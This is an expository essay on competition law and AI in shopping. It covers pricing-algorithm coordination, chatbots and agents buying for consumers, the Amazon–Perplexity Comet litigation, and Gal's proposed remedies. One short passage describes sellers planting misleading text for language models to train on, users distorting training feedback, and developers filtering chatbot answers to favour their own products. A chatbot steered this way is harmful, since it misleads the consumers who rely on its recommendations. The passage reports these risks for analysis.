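Even the best program for buying pet food has to reach pet owners through phones, app stores and browsers that a few firms control. American law can sometimes force a monopolist to give competitors access, but it generally cannot limit the price, and a monopoly is hard to prove. If Apple and Google each restricted their app stores without an agreement between them, and neither had a monopoly, the law might offer no remedy.

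Competition law is also a weak tool for opening up data. A program with access to a pet's history will usually make better choices, but a firm doesn't violate competition law merely because its success has let it collect better data. Gal and Elkin-Koren suggest that other rules may be necessary, such as a right for consumers to transfer their data to another service. Common data formats would help newcomers use the transferred data, but requiring a particular format could make data collection less efficient for firms already doing it.

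A platform could exclude rivals by bundling its shopping program with free maps and a calendar, so that a program that only buys pet food struggles to compete. It could also impose price parity, which would prevent a pet-food maker from selling more cheaply to anyone else, or demand exclusivity, which would prevent the maker from supplying competing programs. Software can also exclude a seller less visibly, such as when a package-size requirement rules out the cheapest supplier even though the pet owner does not care about the size. The authors think existing competition law is better equipped for exclusionary conduct than for the other two problems.

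### Chatbots as shopping advisers

*Is Generative AI the Algorithmic Consumer We Are Waiting For?* (Gal and Zac, 2024) calls chatbots such as ChatGPT "truncated" algorithmic consumers because they help with part of the shopping but leave the final decision to the user. A chatbot can weigh a budget, preferred brands and required features in one conversation, while a traditional search engine mainly provides links.

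Gal and Zac worry mainly that chatbots favour well-known answers. A language model learns from its training text to predict the most plausible next word. If someone asks for the best washing machine, it is likely to name the brand that most websites have recommended over many years. It may leave out a better machine from a new company because that machine has few reviews. A program that reserves purchases for newcomers would have the opposite effect.

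Their evidence came from questions about culture. Michal Shur-Ofry, a legal scholar, had asked language models, among other things, to name the three most important people of the nineteenth century, and found that the answers tended towards popular choices. Gal and Zac knew of no similar study of consumer markets. They also acknowledged that the answers depend on the training data and on how the user phrases the question. A model that can search current websites might find the new washing machine.

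The effect could grow stronger if users trust a single confident answer and look no further, or if they write fewer reviews because they expect fewer people to read them. Future models may then train on text that earlier chatbots wrote, which would repeat the same recommendations.

Chatbots can also be manipulated. Sellers could plant misleading text for models to learn from, and users could distort the feedback that developers use for training. A developer could also filter the answers to favour its own products.

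Gal and Zac propose no new regulation. They stress that consumers need to learn how to question chatbots, and note that developers have some incentive to filter out manipulation. But while a user who asks for new brands may find them, one who does not know what is missing has no reason to ask. Developers also have little incentive to stop manipulation that they profit from.

They were not very worried about invented products, because the user would discover the mistake when trying to buy one. But this check would not protect the owner of an allergic dog from a false claim about a real product's ingredients.

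### Why a few agents could take over

An AI agent can both advise a consumer and complete the purchase. Many researchers expect a few firms to dominate these services because those firms have the most data. In *Fueling Concentration*, Agranat and Gal (2025) are less sure that data is the main obstacle for newcomers, who can often use public data, buy data or train on artificial data. Additional data also eventually brings little improvement. They focus on bargaining power instead.

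In their account, an agent with many users can threaten to take more business away from a seller, so it gets better terms. Those terms attract more users, which makes the threat stronger. Suppose one agent gets its users 10% off pet food and a smaller competitor gets 2%. New pet owners will tend to choose the first agent, and some of the competitor's users will switch to it. Network scientists call this tendency to join a network's best-connected members "preferential attachment". The market could tip towards a few large agents even if smaller ones have better technology.

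An agent can also combine its power across products. If it buys torches and tomatoes for its users, it can use both sets of purchases as leverage with a retailer that sells both, such as Target. Agranat and Gal imagine an agent with 20% of torch buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers. None of these shares would normally suggest a monopoly, but together they could give the agent considerable influence over the retailer. The 35% guideline for buyer groups would not reveal this influence, because it is applied to one market at a time.

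Even if an authority proved that an agent was dominant, the agent might not be breaking the law. Its users chose it independently, and obtaining better terms for them does not exclude anyone. Joseph Harrington, the economist who proposed banning certain pricing algorithms, argues against condemning an agent's growth if it results from real benefits to users. Regulators could try to separate order pooling from the rest of the service, but Agranat and Gal think this could be difficult.

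Gal and Elkin-Koren propose legal or technical measures to stop any one agent from gathering too much purchasing or selling power, within a market or across several. They also want to reduce artificial barriers to new agents, such as dominant firms' restrictions on essential inputs. They do not say how large an agent may become. This conflicts with Gal's 2023 proposal, because a larger buyer group's order is more likely to tempt a seller to abandon a coordinated price. A strict size limit could therefore protect competition between agents but make the agents less useful against coordinating sellers.

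The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that agents bargain for their users as a group. If an agent only pays the posted price for each person, a million users give it little more bargaining power than ten. People might also use several agents and compare their offers, which would weaken the market's tendency to tip.

### Amazon and the shopping agents of 2026

By 2026, agents could carry out the purchase stage that Gal and Elkin-Koren had described. The assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, can enter a user's password-protected Amazon account, look for products and buy them at the user's direction. Large platforms are also developing shopping tools. Ticong's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that in March 2026 Meta was testing one in its chatbot that showed some American users a selection of products.

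Comet still does less than the pet-food program. It waits for the user's instructions instead of detecting that the bag is nearly empty. It also shops in each user's own account, so the orders are not pooled and do not create the kind of buyer power Gal had in mind.

In her 2023 article, Gal warned that sellers could use bot-blocking technology against algorithmic consumers, and suggested that regulators might have to limit it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about an algorithmic consumer's access to a seller's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that, before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to make Comet's assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

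Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It argued that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping on its site worse and created privacy risks. It also said it had to filter out ad views generated by automated visits before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

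The federal trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the account holder had agreed, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The ruling would have let a store exclude an agent that its own customers had chosen.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. The court reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

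The narrow ruling concerns laws on computer access, not competition law, and does not require Amazon to admit shopping agents. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. It also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A pet owner who sends Comet to Amazon might therefore be breaking her contract with the store.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported that by 21 September Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and gone back to court against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the Ninth Circuit. The appeals court had relied on the evidence before it that Comet users reach Amazon through their own computers. If new facts show that Perplexity's servers play a larger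 part, a court could decide that Perplexity is accessing the store after all.

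## Gal's remedies for coordination the law does not prohibit

In 2023, Gal proposed four remedies for coordination without an agreement, after finding problems with the main proposals other scholars had made. One is pooled buying by algorithmic consumers, which works only if stores give the buying programs access. The other three act on sellers: stricter merger review, a "disruptive" algorithm that undercuts the coordinated price, and a temporary freeze on one seller's price.

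### Proposals Gal finds wanting

Gal starts from two assumptions. Pricing algorithms have real benefits, such as lower costs, and firms must be able to understand and follow any rule about them. She objects to six proposals fairly briefly:

- Leave algorithms alone. Some scholars argue that mistaken intervention would cost more than coordination does, and that small firms would suffer most from losing cheap automatic pricing. Gal replies that nobody can compare these costs without knowing which remedy regulators would use.
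- Ban pricing algorithms. This would also remove their benefits.
- Improve detection. Authorities could hire data scientists and use software to monitor prices. They would learn how common coordination is, but finding it does not make it illegal.
- Make algorithms public. Outsiders could check how firms set prices, but rivals could read the code too and coordinate more easily. Gal suggests that firms might show their code to the authorities but not to each other.
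- Ban the harm. The law could prohibit the supra-competitive price itself, but an authority would then have to say which prices are allowed, which amounts to price regulation.
- Change firms' incentives from outside. High fines might steer algorithms away from coordinated prices, but only if coordination were illegal.

One incentive scheme can be used even when the coordination is legal. The economists Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest proposed that when a seller cuts its price, an online marketplace should keep displaying that seller's offer even if rivals then charge less. The seller keeps some of its new customers after the rivals respond, so the cut is more likely to be profitable. Gal finds the idea interesting but notes that it works only on platforms and that shoppers would see fewer offers.

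Gal gives most attention to rules on how firms design their algorithms. In a 2020 article in the journal *Science*, Calvano and colleagues proposed that a regulator approve each pricing algorithm before use and prohibit pricing rules that lead to coordination. In their simulations, algorithms priced competitively if they could not remember past prices or gave no weight to future profits. A regulator might therefore be able to remove the harmful part of a program and leave the rest.

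Gal's first objection is that courts have for decades accepted coordination without an agreement, so legislators might have to change the law. She also doubts that regulators could reliably identify the harmful rules. An algorithm that competes against four rivals in a test may coordinate when it faces only one, and a learning algorithm may change its strategy after the regulator has approved it.

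Her most serious objection is that nobody knows how much weight a firm should give to its rivals' prices. A firm considering a better product needs to know what competitors charge, because it hopes to recover its investment by charging slightly more. If a regulator let an algorithm base half its price on rivals' prices, nobody could tell from economic theory whether half was too much. Calvano and colleagues compared their proposal to removing race and gender from the data that hiring software uses. Gal rejects the comparison because rivals' prices are useful in setting a price, while race and gender are not integral to choosing an employee.

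The later paper *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) partly addresses the problem of identification. It proposes a test that uses data to check whether the outcome would be competitive under some possible costs and demand, so the authority does not need to know the seller's actual costs or demand. The paper also supports Gal's doubts about laboratory tests, since a simulation may reveal little about how an algorithm will respond to situations it left out. Better identification would still not settle what the algorithm should do instead.

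### Stricter merger review

An authority can block a merger because of its likely effect on the market, without proving an agreement or declaring any algorithm illegal. Merger review is therefore the least radical of Gal's remedies that act on sellers. She developed this remedy with Daniel Rubinfeld, an economist at New York University and Berkeley.

Authorities usually screen mergers by measuring concentration. A common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, so it rises as fewer and larger firms remain. *The Impact of Algorithms and AI on Merger Policy* (Gal and Rubinfeld, 2023) says that current thresholds rest on the assumption that mergers in markets with four or more firms are unlikely to lead to coordination. Gal and Rubinfeld would consider lower thresholds where the risk of algorithmic coordination is high. Gal notes that the OECD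 has recommended looking at mergers that reduce the number of firms from five to four.

The experiment by Keppo and colleagues gives some support for this because coordination weakened with a fourth seller and almost disappeared with a fifth. A merger that reduces five sellers to four could therefore matter, although one from four to three would do more damage. These results come from separate simulated markets with identical agents, not from real mergers.

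Authorities also tend to worry less when the remaining firms are very different. A large retailer with low costs and a small one with high costs may want different prices, and each has trouble estimating the other's costs. Gal and Rubinfeld would give such differences less weight, because software can estimate a dissimilar rival's costs and may reduce that rival's incentive to undercut.

Gal adds several ways in which a merger could make coordination easier:

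- It removes an algorithm that was slowing coordination. In her example, three of five sellers use programs that follow a leader's price and two use learning algorithms. If a merger removes one learning algorithm, the market may settle on a high price sooner.
- It gives the buyer data that helps distinguish a rival's price cut from a fall in demand.
- It gives the buyer a better algorithm, or shows it how a rival sets prices. When Amazon bought a minority stake in the delivery company Deliveroo, the British competition authority considered this risk, and the firms had to show that their algorithms worked differently.
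- It joins firms in different regions or industries, so that an algorithm can answer a price cut in one market by retaliating in another.

Competition authorities would miss some of these mergers under current rules, because firms generally have to report a merger only if their turnover is large enough, and a start-up with a valuable pricing algorithm may have almost no sales. Gal recommends Germany's solution, which is to consider the price of the deal as well.

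Firms normally inspect each other's assets before a merger, so two competitors could start merger talks with no intention of merging, as an excuse to exchange code. Michael Coutts, whose work Gal draws on heavily, suggests limiting what firms may reveal at this stage. For example, they might disclose how much revenue an algorithm generates, or show the code only to a third party.

Algorithms can also weaken the case against a merger. If firms can already coordinate legally, they have less need to merge to raise prices, so they may be merging to cut costs. Gal imagines an industry large enough for only three efficient producers, where algorithms let six keep prices high. Buyers pay too much either way, and with six producers the industry also wastes resources.

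Gal and Rubinfeld go beyond coordination. The abstract of *Algorithms, AI and Mergers* (2024), their full article, lists seven kinds of harm:

- cartels;
- oligopolistic coordination;
- high prices set by one firm alone;
- different prices for different customers;
- predatory pricing, in which a firm accepts losses to drive out a competitor;
- selective pricing, in which a buyer offers some suppliers more in order to secure an input;
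- making datasets less compatible with those of other firms.

They want authorities to examine how algorithms affect the conditions for each, partly because other competition and consumer laws do not deal with these effects efficiently.

Officials have taken up part of this. In *Revising the U.S. DOJ-FTC Horizontal Merger Guidelines*, Gal and Rubinfeld asked the American authorities to take account of either merging firm's use of AI pricing. According to Charles River Associates' *Algorithms, AI, and coordinated effects under the draft 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023), the authorities' 2023 draft suggested that algorithms may make coordination more likely after a merger because they increase market transparency and speed up responses to price cuts. British guidelines from 2021 also recognise that algorithms can speed up responses, and Gal calls this recognition a first step.

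Other scholars disagree about how much merger review has to change. Coutts, in *Mergers, Acquisitions and Merger Control in an Algorithmic Pricing World* (2023), found the European, British and Australian systems "broadly adequate" for mergers involving pricing algorithms. The legal scholar Iacobucci (2024) expects better data and AI pricing to bring coordination to many markets that are now too complex for it. In a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024), he agrees with Gal and Rubinfeld that merger review should be stricter, but only in the short run.

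The time limit matters because blocking a merger protects buyers only if the firms would compete when kept separate. If software can keep prices high among eight sellers, stopping two of them from merging achieves little. Gal accepts that authorities may find merger control ineffective in many markets. Merger control also does nothing about two neighbouring petrol stations that already coordinate and have no plans to merge.

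### Paying one seller to undercut the rest

Gal says she does not necessarily advocate the disruptive algorithm or the price freeze, and offers both to start a discussion. By the end of the article she is more positive about disruptive algorithms run by market participants and includes them in a "call for action", while the freeze remains a thought experiment.

Coordination is harder when sellers face unpredictable changes, or "noise". A disruptive algorithm deliberately creates noise by ignoring the coordinated price. A regulator could run one itself, but it has no goods to sell, so Gal prefers that it pay an existing supplier to charge less for a limited time. The regulator would first warn the sellers, since the threat alone might bring prices down. It would then choose a supplier, perhaps by auction, and keep the length of the subsidy secret. Large buyers or consumer associations could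 also fund the scheme.

The earlier example with invented numbers shows how this might work. Sellers A and B each pay $6 a unit, charge $10 and sell 50 units a day, so each earns $200 a day. A regulator offers to pay A to charge $7. If A can supply all 100 units, B would sell nothing at $10, so it also charges $7. Each then earns $50 a day from sales, and buyers save $300 a day.

A loses $150 a day but may accept a smaller subsidy, because if it refuses and B accepts, A's profit falls to $50 anyway, without a subsidy. Each seller therefore has a reason to accept before the other does. Gal describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sellers would be better off if both refused, and firms whose prices already depend on mutual restraint might manage to do so.

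The scheme also requires A to have enough capacity, or at least to hide its limits. If B knows that A can supply only 60 units, it can keep its price at $10 and sell the other 40, earning $160 a day instead of the $50 it would earn by matching. Gal adds that the products must be similar, since customers loyal to one brand may not switch, and that the products must stay on the market long enough for the disruptor to expand.

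Gal worries that the remedy could discourage investment and new entry if firms expect the government to push down their future profits. But she argues that it targets profits from coordination rather than from better products, and that sellers have no right to market conditions that keep prices high. A regulator could also push prices too low, so she would simulate the effects first and use the remedy only where the harm is large and milder measures would not work.

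It is also unclear whether low prices would last after the subsidy ended. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, prices recovered after a forced cut. A disruptor might have a lasting effect if it used the subsidy to expand and reduce its costs, which Gal considers possible. The German petrol data offer indirect support, because margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted the software. But a station without the software is different from one that a regulator pays to undercut. The studies available to Gal in 2023 assumed that every algorithm was set to maximise its owner's profit, and she suggested new experiments with a disruptor.

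### Freezing one competitor's price

The price freeze adapts an idea from Aaron Edlin, who wanted to stop monopolists from driving out competitors with temporary low prices. He proposed freezing a monopolist's price after it makes a cut, which would make this strategy more expensive. Gal would instead freeze a high price so that competitors can undercut it.

An authority would first have to find a supra-competitive price that probably results from coordination. It would choose one of the sellers, perhaps at random, and notify it shortly before freezing its price. During the freeze, the seller could sell as much as it liked but could not change its price, quality, service or terms. Its competitors could charge whatever they wanted. The authority could later repeat this with another seller.

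The freeze removes the rapid retaliation that makes price cuts unprofitable. Suppose the authority freezes A's price at $10 for 30 days. If B charges $9 and takes every sale, it earns $300 a day instead of $200. Over the 30 days, B earns $3,000 more and A earns $6,000 less.

However, if buyers always choose the cheaper seller, B can charge $9.99 instead of $9, take every sale and earn $399 a day. Buyers then save only one cent a unit. With only two sellers, no one else can push B's price lower. More sellers would make lower prices more likely, because those whose prices are not frozen might undercut each other, but their algorithms could also settle just below the frozen price.

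Gal expects much of the benefit to come from the threat of a freeze. In her example, five firms coordinate, and each has a 20% chance of being selected and losing $1,000,000. A firm that cares only about average profit would give up to $200,000 to avoid the risk.

This calculation leaves out the chance of gaining from someone else's freeze. In the two-seller illustration, each seller has a 50% chance of losing $6,000 and a 50% chance of gaining $5,970 by charging $9.99. The average loss is only $15, so neither has much reason to lower its price in advance. The threat would be stronger if a seller could avoid selection by charging less than its rival. Gal would allow a seller that often raises its price first to be given a higher chance of selection, which would at least make leading a price rise riskier.

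Several other things could go wrong:

- B may not have the capacity to serve A's customers.
- B may decline to undercut A because it expects A to show the same restraint when B's turn comes.
- If purchases are large and rare, the freeze would have to last a very long time to matter.
- A long freeze could drive A out of business and leave B with a monopoly.
- The public may object to an authority that forbids a shop to lower its prices.

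In the closest variation, proposed by Guy Sagi, a seller could trigger the freeze itself by making a significant price cut. The authority would then freeze its rivals' prices at their earlier, higher level. This rewards a substantial cut, so it avoids the one-cent problem. Gal objects that the authority would have to monitor the quality and terms of almost every firm in the market, and that less efficient firms might not survive. William Bishop proposed in 1983 that all sellers submit secret price bids and keep to them for a long period. Gal replies that sellers could not then pass on lower costs or respond properly to a newcomer.

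Austria has used a milder restriction on timing. According to Gal, since 2009 its petrol stations have been allowed to cut prices immediately but have had to wait 24 hours before raising them in response to a rival. The rule makes price rises riskier, because a station may lose a day's customers if others keep their prices low. It could also discourage cuts, because an algorithm may learn that it cannot quickly reverse them.

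### When algorithms justify a different rule

All these remedies risk either stopping harmless conduct (a false positive) or allowing harmful conduct to continue (a false negative). Gal and Jorge Padilla, an economist at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, weigh these two kinds of mistake in *A general framework for analyzing the effects of algorithms* (2025). They use decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty.

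In their 2024 preprint, they explain how a lawmaker should choose between them. The law should presume that the conduct is illegal if harm is sufficiently more plausible than a benefit, presume that it is legal if a benefit is sufficiently more plausible than harm, and presume neither if the two are similarly plausible. The other side should be able to challenge a presumption unless gathering the evidence would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent.

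Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 uses of a practice are harmful. Permitting a harmful use costs society $10 million, and prohibiting a harmless one costs $2 million. Permitting all 100 uses costs $100 million and prohibiting them all costs $180 million, so the law should permit the practice. If algorithms raise the number of harmful uses to 30, permitting the practice costs $300 million and prohibiting it costs $140 million, so the law should presume it illegal. If a reliable investigation costs $1 million per case, firms should be able to challenge that presumption, because investigating all 100 uses costs $100 million, less than the $140 million cost of prohibiting the harmless ones. If an investigation costs $2 million per case, firms should not be able to challenge it, because the total rises to $200 million.

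Gal and Padilla identify six possible effects of algorithms on competition law:

- a need for stricter rules;
- no need for change;
- a stronger need to apply an existing rule;
- a need for laxer rules;
- a need for new prohibitions;
- a need for different indicators of harm.

Their discussion of predatory pricing contains an argument for stricter rules. Economists of the Chicago School thought predation was usually irrational, because a large firm that cuts its price loses money on far more sales than its small competitor does. Algorithms weaken this reasoning by identifying the customers most likely to switch. If a shop has 900 customers and only 50 might leave, it can offer low prices to those 50 and keep charging the other 850 full price.

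The same discussion contains an argument for laxer rules. Predation can work by making a newcomer or its lenders believe that demand has fallen. Software may help them recognise that the low prices are a temporary attack, and discounts aimed at only some customers are a clue. If newcomers and lenders are harder to fool, this form of predation becomes less effective.

Gal and Padilla also question whether a finding of coordination risk should require proof, as it does in some cases, that newcomers cannot easily enter the market. An algorithm might set a price low enough to deter newcomers but still above the competitive level, or make it easy for a newcomer to join the coordination. Easy entry would then be a less reliable sign that buyers are safe from coordination.

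Gal and Padilla conclude that when firms use sophisticated algorithms, existing presumptions more often add false negatives than false positives. But their method requires estimates of how often a practice causes harm and how much damage each mistake does, and they acknowledge that economic research on these effects is at an early stage. For algorithmic coordination, nobody yet knows how many markets are affected. A lawmaker could therefore use the framework to identify what they would need to find out before adopting a price freeze, but not to decide whether to adopt one.
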